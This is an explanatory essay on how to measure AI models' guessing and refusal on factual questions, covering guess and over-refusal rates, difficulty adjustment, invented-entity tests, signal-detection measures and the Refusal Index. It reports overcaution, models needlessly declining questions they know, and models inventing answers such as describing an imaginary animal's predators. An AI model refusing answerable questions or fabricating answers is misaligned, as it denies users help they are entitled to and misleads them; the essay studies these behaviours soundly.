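The main objection to forced answers is that a model might have said something else if it had chosen to answer. Pan and colleagues found that changing the prompt seldom changed whether an answer was right, but this finding covers only questions that models answered under both prompts. Answers to questions that a model tends to decline may be less stable. A tester can check some of these questions by sampling repeatedly with the option to abstain, as in CalibraRL, and comparing the voluntary answers with the forced ones. This check is impossible for questions that the model always declines.

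The wording of the question seems to matter less than the instructions around it. Calderon and colleagues compared formal and conversational phrasings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. But in Know2Guess, Llama-3-8B's overall score ranged from 28% to 44% depending on the instructions. The tester should therefore use the same reasoning setting for labelling and scoring and, apart from the option to abstain, the same instructions. If a model reasons only in the labelling run, it will seem to decline questions it knows when it couldn't have answered them without reasoning.

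Lucky guesses raise coverage, and they raise it more for a model that knows less. Suppose S and L each have a 5% chance of being right when forced to guess on a question they don't know. S declined 420 such questions and L declined 120, so in the forced run S would get 21 more answers right and L would get 6 more. Coverage would rise by 2.1 percentage points for S and 0.6 for L, and each model's guess rate would rise by about one point.

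Repeated sampling removes most of this luck if the model's guesses vary. A model that picks blindly from four options on each try has a 0.35% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right. Sampling doesn't help if the model makes the same lucky guess every time. Also requiring it to answer the reversed question makes such consistent luck less likely. Testers can also choose questions that are hard to guess, as *Inside-Out* does.

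The tester should also draw separate samples for labelling and scoring. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and a question is labelled "known" if the model gets at least seven of ten tries right. About 17 questions would get that label by chance. If the tester scored the model on those same tries, it would appear at least 70% accurate on these questions, but it would get only about half of them right in a fresh run.

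A comparison should also report results at several thresholds, such as three, five and seven correct answers out of ten. If one model has the lower guess rate at all of them, the choice of threshold doesn't explain the difference. If the order changes between thresholds, as it does for A and B, the guess rate alone doesn't show which model is more inclined to guess.

Graded knowledge avoids choosing a threshold. CalibraRL provides one way to calculate it. For each question, Zhang and colleagues start by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely and then update on the sampled answers, leaving out refusals. With *C* right and *W* wrong, the estimate of the model's accuracy follows a Beta distribution:

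$$p \sim \text{Beta}(1 + C,\; 1 + W)$$

One right answer out of one gives an average estimate of 67%, and so does seven out of ten. But the chance that the true accuracy is below one half is 25% in the first case and 11% in the second, so the distribution shows how far to trust each estimate. CalibraRL uses that chance to set the reward for declining during training. Replacing this varying reward with a fixed reward of zero modestly lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B's attempted answers, from 68.7% to 67.1% averaged over three datasets.

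The same idea yields a graded guess rate. This formula is an extension of the definitions used so far, not a published measure. Let *p* be the model's chance of getting a question right if it has to answer, and *t* its chance of attempting the question when free to decline. Each question then counts as unknown to the extent that the model gets it wrong:

$$g = \frac{\sum (1-p)\,t}{\sum (1-p)}$$

Coverage becomes the average of *p*. The expected share of wrong answers is still (1 − *a*)*g* if the model's decision to answer on a given run doesn't depend on whether it would be right on that run. That equation fails with a strict threshold, because the model sometimes gets questions counted as "unknown" right.

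If A and B each get half of their shaky questions right, the graded guess rate is 47% for A and 42% for B. If they get 80% right, it is 38% for A and 41% for B. The order reverses when both get about 72% right, and a tester can compare that figure with each model's measured accuracy on its shaky questions. The attempt rates for solid, shaky and absent questions are also worth publishing because they show that A guesses more when it half knows the answer and B guesses more when it doesn't know the answer at all.

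## Choosing the questions on which to compare

A guess rate is an average over the questions a model doesn't know, and no two models have the same gaps. Model S doesn't know 700 of the 1,000 answers and Model L doesn't know 300, so S's guess rate of 40% and L's of 60% were measured on largely different questions. L's gaps are probably more obscure, since it knows more. If models guess more readily on some kinds of question than on others, part of the difference between the two rates comes from the questions. A tester can accept the mismatch, compare the models only on questions that both know or neither knows, adjust for difficulty, or write new questions that no model could answer.

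### Each model's own questions

The simplest choice is to calculate each model's guess rate (*g*) and over-refusal rate (*h*) from its own sets of known and unknown questions, which can be identified with, for instance, the forced second run that Pan and colleagues use. This uses every question on the test, and it describes what each model's users will encounter when they ask similar questions.

Some researchers report the same quantities under other names. Yuqing Yang and co-authors introduced the over-conservativeness score, which corresponds to *h*, in their 2023 work on aligning models for honesty. Beside it they put a prudence score, the share of the questions a model should refuse that it does refuse, or 1 − *g*. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) still uses both, and averages them into an honesty score:

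$$\text{honesty} = \frac{\text{prudence} + (1-\text{over-conservativeness})}{2} = 1 - \frac{g+h}{2}$$

S has an honesty score of 75%, and L has a score of 67.5%. The formula doesn't include knowledge coverage, and a model that answers everything, refuses everything or refuses at random gets 50%.

The scores equal 1 − *g* and *h* only if "should refuse" means that the model being tested would get the question wrong. The Phoenix-VL tests instead set the expected behaviour for each question in advance. The questions to refuse fall into eight categories, such as requests for live prices, private information or predictions of an unknowable future. A model could refuse all of these and still invent answers about obscure real people.

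*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as known if the model itself answered it correctly before being trained to refuse, then sorts the trained model's responses into a table. The table has no cell for a question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. This matters little if the training only teaches refusal, but if a new version had learned more facts, some of its correct answers would have no place in the table.

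They also summarise the results with F-scores, which again depend on how much the model knows. One, F1-abs, is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of unknown questions that the model declines, and the share of its refusals that fall on unknown questions. The second share rises with the number of unknown questions. A model that knows 5% of a test and refuses everything gets an F1-abs of 97%. After R-Tuning, an earlier method of refusal training, Llama-3-8B scored 96.1 on SimpleQA and 71.6 on the easier TriviaQA. The higher score is weak evidence of better judgement on SimpleQA, because the model knows little of that test and could get most of the score by refusing nearly every question.

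*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) combines F1-abs with a matching score for answers into one "reliability" score. It rises with right answers and proper refusals, and falls with wrong answers and needless refusals. This makes it good for comparing methods on one starting model, but it is harder to interpret between models. The two models in the earlier example have coverage of 20% and 80%, and both guess on half of the questions they don't know and decline a fifth of those they do know. Both have an honesty score of 65%, but their reliability scores are 51% and 57%.

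The honesty score still compares the models on different questions, and it isn't obvious which model this favours. If mistakes are hardest to notice on the hardest questions, as a commenter suggested about Claude Opus 4.8, a knowledgeable model looks worse than it is. But a model might also easily decline a question about something it has never come across, which would make the knowledgeable model look better than it is.

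### Questions that both models know or neither knows

To remove the difference in questions, the tester can cross-tabulate what S and L know.

| | L knows | L doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| S knows | 280 | 20 |
| S doesn't know | 420 | 280 |

The 280 questions that neither model knows measure guessing. If S answers 98 of them and L answers 168, their guess rates are 35% and 60%. The 280 questions that both models know measure over-refusal. If S declines 26 of those and L declines 7, their over-refusal rates are 9% and 2.5%.

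On these figures, L does guess more readily than S. The gap is 25 percentage points here, compared with 20 on each model's own questions, because S's own questions include the 420 that only L knows, and S guesses more often on those (43%). Both models face the same questions here, so differences in topic, wording or difficulty can't explain the 25-point gap.

Even when neither model knows an answer, one may be closer to knowing it than the other. L knows more, so more of the 280 shared gaps are likely to be facts that it almost knows, while S may have no idea about them. If models guess more when they almost know an answer, L would guess more on these questions even if it were as cautious as S.

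Shared questions are also unrepresentative. L declines 5% of all the questions it can answer but only 2.5% of those S can answer too, because a question that even S can answer is likely to be easy for L. A buyer who relied on the shared set would expect L's rate of needless refusals to be half what the full test shows.

Faulty questions tend to be counted as unknown to both models. *HalluHard* cites an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is in error. If 30 of 1,000 reference answers were wrong, the grader would reject true answers from both models, and nearly all 30 questions would fall among the 280 counted as unknown to both. They would make up about 11% of that set, and each true answer to them would count as a guess.

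The biggest drawback is that the shared sets are small. S and L agree on only 560 of the 1,000 questions, so the other 440 go unused, and each model added to the comparison removes more. The strongest model limits the number of shared gaps. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the AA-Omniscience questions right, so any comparison that includes it has shared gaps on at most about 21% of the test. The weakest model limits the number of questions that every model knows, so one that knows 5% of a 1,000-question test leaves at most 50. If ten models each missed half of such a test independently, they would have about one gap in common. Real models miss many of the same questions, so they would share more gaps than that. A leaderboard built on shared sets would also have to recalculate every model's figures whenever a new model was added.

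### Adjusting for difficulty

Demographers have a similar problem when they compare death rates in a town of young families and a town of pensioners. They calculate the rate within each age group and then average the groups with the same weights for both towns. A tester can treat difficulty like age. The steps are to sort the questions into levels of difficulty, find each model's guess rate on its unknown questions within each level, and average:

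$$g_{\text{std}} = \sum_k w_k\, g_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Here *g*ₖ is the model's guess rate at level *k*, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that level, which is the same for every model.

The adjustment can change a ranking. In an invented example, a developer tests two versions of a model on 500 questions about familiar subjects and 500 about obscure ones.

| | Old version: unknown | Old version: answered anyway | New version: unknown | New version: answered anyway |
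|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 300 | 180 (60%) | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| Obscure | 400 | 80 (20%) | 360 | 90 (25%) |
| All | 700 | 260 (37%) | 400 | 118 (29.5%) |

The new version guesses more often than the old one on both familiar and obscure subjects, but its overall guess rate is lower, at 29.5% compared with 37%. The overall rate fell because the new version has learned most of the familiar answers, so its remaining gaps are mainly on obscure subjects, where both versions usually decline to answer. From the overall rate alone, the developer might wrongly announce that the new version is more cautious. With equal weights for familiar and obscure subjects, the adjusted rates are 40% for the old version and 47.5% for the new one.

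The choice of weights doesn't affect the ranking here, because the new version guesses more at each level. Weighting the levels by the new version's gaps, which are 10% familiar and 90% obscure, gives 24% for the old version and 29.5% for the new. If the new version had guessed on only 10% of its obscure gaps, the two versions would tie at 40% with equal weights. More weight on familiar subjects would then favour the old version, and more weight on obscure ones would favour the new. A tester with a particular use in mind can base the weights on the questions users ask. Without one, the rates at each level are more useful than the average. The same method works for over-refusal, with known questions in place of unknown ones.

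The difficulty levels must be set without using the models under comparison. If "hard" meant that these two models got the question wrong, all the gaps in their knowledge would be hard by definition and there would be nothing to adjust for. Two reasonable but imperfect measures of difficulty are the share of a panel of other models that answers the question correctly and the popularity of its subject. A panel drawn from one developer may do well on the same topics as that developer's next model.

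With only two levels, some of the original problem remains, since the new version's 360 obscure gaps may still be more obscure than the old version's 400. More levels would help, but they would leave fewer gaps in each. In the example, 40 questions already carry half the weight, and chance alone could move the 70% by about 14 points either way. If the new version had known all 500 familiar answers, it would have had no guess rate for that level, and the tester would have had to drop the level for both versions and say that the result covers only obscure subjects. Fable's gaps, spread over ten levels, would average at most about 2% of the test per level, with far fewer in the easiest levels.

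Regression makes better use of sparse data because it doesn't need separate boxes. For questions that a model doesn't know, a logistic regression takes the form

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = c_m + b\,d_i$$

where *q* is the chance that model *m* answers question *i* anyway, *d*ᵢ is the question's difficulty, and *c*ₘ is the model's tendency to guess at a given difficulty. In the example, the new version's odds of answering are 1.6 times the old version's on familiar subjects and 1.3 times on obscure ones, and a regression would report one figure in between. It can also take account of topic and question type. The danger is that it will produce a figure even if one model has no gaps at some levels, and that part of the comparison then depends entirely on the assumed formula.

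Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate the difficulty of every question and the ability of every model together, from the record of which models got which questions right when they had to answer. In the simplest version,

$$\Pr(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m - d_i)}}$$

where θₘ is the model's ability. This permits a different comparison, at an equal distance from each model's own limit. The tester could look at how S behaves on questions it has a 10% chance of getting right, and how L behaves on the harder questions it has a 10% chance of getting right. That would deal with the problem of L half knowing more of the shared gaps. The method needs results from many models to estimate difficulty well. It also assumes a single scale of difficulty, which fails if one model is strong on medicine and another on sport.

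### Questions about things that don't exist

All these methods require the tester to find out what each model knows. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids that step by using questions about things that don't exist, because auditing a language model's vast training data is very hard. The test is called UnknownBench. One part has 2,078 questions about invented animals, countries, medicines and the like, and 2,072 about real ones, written from the same templates. For example, "What is the capital city of Eprurg?" appears alongside the same question about France. Other parts use questions with false premises (such as why human blood is colourless) or real search queries with one noun replaced by an invented word.

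GPT-4 did best of the 2023 models, declining 65% of the unanswerable questions and 12% of the answerable ones. When asked about the predators of the imaginary Ruksoup, Vicuna-13B replied that people hunt it for its meat.

The controls are essential because a model can do well on unanswerable questions just by objecting to everything. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, told Llama-3.1-8B to point out any false assumption in users' questions. The model challenged 74% of the questions that contained one, up from none without the instruction, but it also challenged 57% of the questions that didn't.

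A set of invented questions is the same for every model and doesn't shrink when another model is added. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, still uses UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. This fixed mix removes the main fault of the F-scores above. But the answerable half doesn't show what a given model knows, so a model that declines an obscure real question because it doesn't know the answer may lose credit.

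A model may behave differently on invented items than on real gaps in its knowledge. *HalluHard* tested this in a controlled experiment with 350 short questions, in seven groups of 50. For artworks and research papers, it used the same question templates for fabricated and niche items, so only the kind of item changed. The niche artworks were by lesser-known artists showing in local galleries, and the niche papers had fewer than 50 citations. For example, one question asks for the dimensions of a real artwork, "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar, and another asks which gallery represents a fabricated one, "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte.

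In both fields, models abstained more on the fabricated items and struggled with the niche ones. The researchers suggest that niche items have left some traces in the training data, while fabricated items have no consistent trace there. A few traces give a guess some chance of being right, which makes the model more likely to guess. This is a hypothesis, since they didn't examine the training data. They also didn't establish which niche items each model knew, so some of the difference in abstention may come from questions a model could answer.

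GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning on, especially on niche items, so a tester who used only fabricated items would probably have underestimated the change.

A larger study found that models rank similarly on both kinds of question. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) gave 14 models, with reasoning off, 750 questions about fabricated entities and 750 about very obscure real facts. They scored each model on how often it held back, how often it avoided an unqualified false answer, and how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy. The models' combined scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.91 (95% interval 0.78 to 0.98), but the average score was lower on obscure facts than on any other category.

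The correlation doesn't show that models use the same judgement in both cases. Neither set had matched answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score well for holding back on both. Models also gave confident, correct answers to 23.6% of the obscure questions, so those questions were not gaps in their knowledge. When people checked a sample across all categories, they found that the automatic classifier had put the rate of holding back about 14 percentage points too low. The study therefore supports using fabricated items to rank models roughly, but not to estimate how often any of them guesses about real facts.

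Wagner's main experiment is a reason to be cautious even about the ranking. It tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on up to 300 questions each. Half of the questions were ones that nobody can answer, such as philosophical questions. Wagner compared three groups of questions, which were the answerable ones the model got right, the answerable ones it got wrong, and the unanswerable ones. For Gemma 2 2B, the table shows each group's average, in standardised units, for the model's confidence in its answer and for a signal read from its internal activity before it answered.

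| | Confidence in the answer | Internal signal of answerability |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

The internal signal separates unanswerable questions from the rest but hardly distinguishes the model's errors from its right answers. Confidence does roughly the reverse. The other four models showed much the same pattern. A model could therefore be good at spotting questions with no answer but still fail to spot the answerable ones it will get wrong. A guess rate on real facts is meant to cover this second kind of question.

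The separation is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier given only the words of each question scored 0.87 at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones (0.5 is chance). Wagner therefore also used real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false premise. On those questions, classifying by wording alone scored only 0.59, and the internal signal's score fell from 0.97–0.99 to 0.69–0.73.

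Invented names seem to be an especially easy case. Gemma's confidence separated questions about invented countries from questions about well-known real ones with a score of 0.90. A classifier trained on its confidence scored only 0.56 on the philosophical questions and 0.50 on the Reddit ones. Wagner attributes the higher score to the model's lower confidence on names it recognises as fictional. This check used one small model, but it fits *HalluHard*'s result for much larger ones.

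Questions about invented things can't replace questions about real things a model doesn't know when estimating its guess rate, because a model that declines to describe an imaginary animal may still invent the dimensions of a real painting. They are useful as a check that a model should pass, since a model that describes the imaginary animal's habits is guessing, whatever else it knows.

Questions about events after a model's training ended are a closer substitute, since they involve real people and ordinary wording. Şenol and colleagues included 750 such questions, and models still got 4.8% right. The events have to postdate the training of every model in the comparison, so the questions need to be replaced regularly. The gap between the end of training and the events will also be longer for some models than for others, and a date in the question may reveal that the event happened after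 training.

### Matching the questions to the comparison

It is best to compare two models on the questions that neither knows and the questions that both know, provided each set has at least a few hundred items. The tester should publish each model's rates on its own questions alongside the rates on these shared sets. Both methods show that L guesses more than S. If their results differed, the tester would next look at the questions that only one model knows, because those would cause the difference.

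Adjusting for question difficulty works better when comparing many models. A fixed panel of outside models can supply the difficulty levels, and each level's weight should stay the same across editions of the leaderboard, so that a new entrant doesn't change other models' scores. Levels where any model has only a few knowledge gaps should be merged with neighbouring levels or left out for all models.

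Versions of one model usually know many of the same facts, so limiting the comparison to shared sets removes fewer questions. If the new version in the earlier example has forgotten nothing, the old version also lacks the answers to all 400 questions the new one doesn't know. The old version would guess on about 24% of these if it guesses as often as it does on other unknown questions of the same difficulty. The new version guesses on 29.5%, so its apparent gain in caution disappears. When the versions differ only in refusal training, the tester can use the starting model's labels for both, but should force answers again after the training on a sample of questions to confirm that what the model knows hasn't changed.

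## Measuring how well refusals track errors

Instructing Model S to be more careful would lower its guess rate and raise its over-refusal rate. S's confidence varies between questions but only roughly predicts its errors, so declining more of the low-confidence questions would avoid some wrong answers and lose some right ones.

The table shows this trade-off for five versions of S. All five know the same facts and are equally good at separating their errors from their right answers. They differ only in how readily they answer. The middle row is the unmodified S.

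| Over-refusal rate (*h*) | Guess rate (*g*) | Share of all questions declined | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 22% | 64% |
| 5% | 54% | 33% | 70% |
| 10% | 40% | 45% | 75% |
| 20% | 24% | 59% | 78% |
| 40% | 10% | 75% | 75% |

The honesty score, which weights the two rates equally, also changes from row to row, so it partly measures willingness to answer. Model L has an over-refusal rate of 5% and a guess rate of 60%. The version of S with the same over-refusal rate has a guess rate of 54%, which is 6 points lower. Most of the 20-point gap between the guess rates of S and L therefore comes from S's greater caution.

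### Separating judgement from willingness

The table relies on signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sights and sounds. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the basic idea that an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. For refusals, the signal is a question the model would get wrong, and the evidence is the model's doubt. Doubt forms two overlapping bell curves, one for questions the model would get right and one, with a higher average, for questions it would get wrong. The model declines to answer whenever its doubt passes the threshold.

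The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is the model's sensitivity, written *d*′. It corresponds to discrimination as used here. The position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the curves, is the criterion, *c*, which corresponds to willingness. Both follow from *g* and *h*:

$$d' = z(1-g) - z(h), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(1-g) + z(h)\big]$$

The function *z* turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. S declines 60% of the questions it would get wrong and 10% of those it would get right:

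$$d'_S = z(0.60) - z(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53$$

L declines 40% and 5%:

$$d'_L = z(0.40) - z(0.05) = -0.25 + 1.64 = 1.39$$

The two models have similar judgement, and chance alone could easily produce the 0.14 gap between them on a test of 1,000 questions. Their criteria differ more, at 0.51 for S and 0.95 for L, so L needs more doubt before it declines.

Real models show the same pattern. Dong and colleagues cite a test of whether a model should call a software tool, on which gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. The two models were about equally good at distinguishing examples that needed the tool from those that didn't, but Gemma rarely called it even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples. Gemma therefore needed to call the tool more often, and Phi less often.

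These measures also help compare generations of a model. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents hold back on tasks they should not carry out. Between two generations of DeepSeek's model, *d*′ hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer model was readier to act without being much better at choosing when to act. GPT-5.5 was also readier to act than GPT-5.4, but it was better at choosing when, with *d*′ rising from 1.37 to 1.78.

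A model's willingness to answer can change while its judgement stays the same. Dong and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of four models, then trained each to imitate its adjusted version. This shifted the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity. Training models on the right decisions instead changed both. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for refusals of unsafe requests.

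However, prompts sometimes change judgement. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave three models simple two-way choices, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative, and warned them that one answer was risky. The models usually became more reluctant to give that answer. *d*′ did not change significantly in 19 of 27 comparisons, but it clearly changed in four, once by 41%.

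The same formula works when a model says whether it knows an answer instead of declining. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's self-reports matched whether it answered correctly 91% of the time, against 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Gemini got 93% of the questions right, so it would have scored 93% by always saying yes. It said yes to 88% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 53% for Claude. Claude had the higher *d*′, at 0.95 against Gemini's 0.68.

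### Where the bell curves fail

The formula for *d*′ assumes that the two curves are equally wide. If they aren't, *d*′ changes with the threshold even when the curves stay the same. In the four open models that Cacioli tested, the ratio of the two widths ranged from 0.78 to 1.18. At a ratio of 0.78, raising the over-refusal rate from 10% to 40% would increase *d*′ by about 0.3, twice the gap between S and L. When two models have very different refusal rates, a tester therefore needs a larger gap in *d*′ to conclude that one model's refusals track its errors better.

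Rates of 0% and 100% cause a different problem, because *z* is then infinite. The usual remedy adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, but this makes *d*′ depend on the length of the test. If S declined none of its 300 known questions, the corrected over-refusal rate would be 0.5/301 and *d*′ would be about 3.2. If it declined none of only 50 known questions, *d*′ would be about 2.6.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had this problem when it asked models which word pairs they had produced and which they had been given. Every model identified all of its own pairs, so differences in *d*′ reflected only how often each model wrongly claimed the pairs it had been given. When a rate is this close to the limit, testers should report the two rates instead of *d*′.

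The criterion allows fewer comparisons than *d*′. Dong and colleagues point out that a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on the test's mix of examples, so values from different tests have no common zero. The values 0.51 and 0.95 can be compared only because S and L took the same test.

### The Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues designed a measure specifically for refusals on factual questions. Their Refusal Index asks whether a model is more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong. It is Spearman's rank correlation, across questions, between the two probabilities:

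$$\text{Refusal Index} = \text{corr}\big(\text{rank}\,P(\text{declines}_i),\ \text{rank}\,P(\text{wrong}_i)\big)$$

A value of 1 means that the chance of refusal always rises with the chance of error, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. Because the index compares ranks, a model that becomes uniformly more cautious should keep the same score. (Read literally, the paper's notation counts a refusal as an error, which would build in a positive correlation. The procedure avoids this by using forced answers.)

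The tester can't see either probability, only whether the model declined on a single try and whether its answer was right. For each model, the ordinary run and a second run that forces it to answer the questions it declined give the four counts in the two-by-two table. Pan and colleagues then use a Gaussian copula, a formula that links two quantities without assuming how each is distributed on its own, to estimate the correlation from these counts.

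The copula gives each question two hidden scores, one for refusal and one for error. Both follow a standard bell curve, and their correlation is *ρ*. The model declines if the first score passes one threshold and would be wrong if the second passes another. If *A* is the share of questions declined and *r* is the share the model would get wrong if it had to answer them all, the thresholds are

$$\tau_A = \Phi^{-1}(1-A), \qquad \tau_r = \Phi^{-1}(1-r)$$

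where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as *z*. The expected share of questions that the model declines and would get wrong is

$$p_{11}(\rho) = P(Z_A > \tau_A,\ Z_r > \tau_r)$$

The other three shares follow by subtraction. They are *A* − *p*₁₁ for questions declined needlessly, *r* − *p*₁₁ for wrong answers and 1 − *A* − *r* + *p*₁₁ for right answers. The tester chooses the *ρ* that makes the observed counts most likely, by maximising

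$$\ell(\rho) = \sum_{j,k} n_{jk}\,\log p_{jk}(\rho)$$

where *n*ⱼₖ is the number of questions in each cell. A last step converts *ρ* to Spearman's correlation:

$$\text{Refusal Index} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right)$$

S declines 45% of the questions and would get 70% wrong if it answered them all. If refusals and errors were unrelated, 31.5% of the questions would be ones that S both declines and would get wrong, but the actual figure is 42%. A *ρ* of 0.74 reproduces this overlap and gives an index of 0.72. L has a *ρ* of 0.72 and an index of 0.70. The two models therefore have similar judgement by this index, as they do by *d*′.

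The fitted copula also predicts how many right answers a model would keep at other refusal rates. If S declined only 15.5% of questions, as L does, it would lose about two of its 300 right answers instead of the 30 it loses now, but it would also give far more wrong answers.

### What the index shows about real models

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models, counting Qwen3-32B twice because they ran it with and without its thinking mode. Their five datasets were SimpleQA, a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, and three sets that supply the model with faulty or misleading documents. These are some of the SimpleQA results:

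| Model | Right | Declined | Refusal Index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 0.52 (0.45–0.60) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 93% | 0.52 (0.41–0.63) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5% | 74% | 0.49 (0.45–0.53) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 50% | 0.42 (0.36–0.49) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 42% | 0.30 (0.23–0.36) |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 0.28 (0.19–0.37) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13% | 31% | 0.27 (0.19–0.34) |
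| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 41% | 0.12 (0.03–0.20) |

GPT-4.1 and its mini version have very different totals because the mini version knows less and refuses five times as often, but their indices are almost equal. The two Gemini models refuse at nearly equal rates but have different indices. Flash's error rate is therefore lower partly because its refusals better match the questions it would get wrong, though it probably also knows more.

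No model scores above 0.52. S and L, at about 0.7, have better judgement than any of the real models in the study.

Pan and colleagues found that a model's family predicted its index better than its size or accuracy did. Accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in the index. The Claude models and all but one of the Qwen models did better than their accuracy would suggest, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models did worse. They conclude that developers' training methods and data matter more than scale.

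The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Four of the families have two models each, and the gap between the two Gemini models is larger than the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The two GLM models also differ, at 0.30 and 0.15. Family may be the best predictor the study examined, but a new Gemini or GLM model might not score like the others in its family.

Pan and colleagues checked the index against a more direct method. They asked each question 100 times, recorded how often the model answered, and measured how well that frequency separated right answers from wrong ones. Across models, this measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the Refusal Index, which is good support for an index that needs at most two answers per question.

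The index ranks models less consistently across tests than accuracy does. Pan and colleagues measured how well rankings agreed across eight settings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random rankings score 0.25. The index scored 0.47 and accuracy scored 0.87, partly because a model that knows more on one test tends to know more on the others. After they removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate, the index scored 0.49 and the other measures scored between 0.30 and 0.39.

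Model rankings can change considerably between the sets with supplied documents. Among the five models with published scores on all of these sets, Mistral Large had the lowest index when a document supported a false statement (0.38) and the highest when the answer was missing from the document (0.52). Deciding when to decline may involve several abilities, so a score on closed-book questions shouldn't be used as a measure of all of them.

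### Does the index stay the same when caution changes?

The main claim for the Refusal Index is that it stays stable when a model becomes more or less cautious. Pan and colleagues tested this claim on the same five open models whose F-scores fell when prompts asked for more caution. The table shows each change in score between the least and most cautious of the four prompts, divided by the model's average score.

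| Model | Change in Refusal Index | Change in F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-123B | +0.06 | −0.16 |
| Qwen2-35B (as labelled in the paper) | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.07 | −0.60 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.14 | −0.71 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.42 | −0.93 |
| Average | +0.07 | −0.54 |
| Average ignoring sign | 0.18 | 0.54 |

The published average change of 0.07 makes the index look steadier than it is, because rises and falls cancel out. The average size of the change, regardless of direction, is about 0.18, or 18% of a model's typical score. That is only a third of the F-score's change. The index isn't constant, but it is much less sensitive to caution than the usual metrics.

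Gemma-3-12B's index changed by 42%. The model got only 5% of the questions right, so its index depends on a small number of known questions. Its main result also contains an error, since the reported index of 0.25 falls outside its 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.19. Without Gemma, the average change is about 0.12.

Changing the prompt alone can therefore move a score by 10% to 20%. The gap between Mistral-123B at 0.39 and Qwen3-32B at 0.34 is about that size, so it could disappear under a different prompt. The gap between the two Gemini models is far too large for a change of prompt to explain, unless their scores are as unstable as Gemma's. The test didn't include them or any other proprietary models.

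The index also assumes that forced answers show what the model would have said, and that refusals reflect missing knowledge rather than, say, a safety policy. The Gaussian copula must also describe how refusals and errors are related.

Pan and colleagues compared the Gaussian copula with three other kinds and found that it fitted best on average. This is weaker evidence for the Gaussian copula than it seems, because a two-by-two table has only one free number once the refusal rate and error rate are fixed. Any copula with one adjustable parameter can match that number exactly if it can produce the observed association. Checking whether a single *ρ* fits all four prompts is a better test, because their refusal rates differ. On this test, the Gaussian copula fits Mistral and Qwen2.5 reasonably well and Gemma poorly.

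### When the model gives its confidence

The tester can learn only which side of the model's confidence threshold a question fell on from whether the model refused it. With confidence figures, the tester can try every threshold and plot the share of right answers above each one against the share of wrong answers above it. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

The area under the ROC curve, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random confidence gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Changing the threshold doesn't affect it. With two bell curves of equal width, it follows directly from *d*′:

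$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

This gives 0.86 for S and 0.84 for L.

Confidence can be measured from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.86 for six open models with one to eight billion parameters on short factual questions. Larger Llama models scored higher, but the largest Qwen3 model had the lowest score of all. This measure can't catch errors the model makes confidently. Models trained to decline low-confidence questions still gave confident wrong answers to 36% of all test items.

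A tester can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, did this with six models on multiple-choice and mathematics questions and measured AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions and got 79% of those right. Answers with the same value can't be ranked against each other, so part of a low AUROC may come from the scale rather than from poor judgement.

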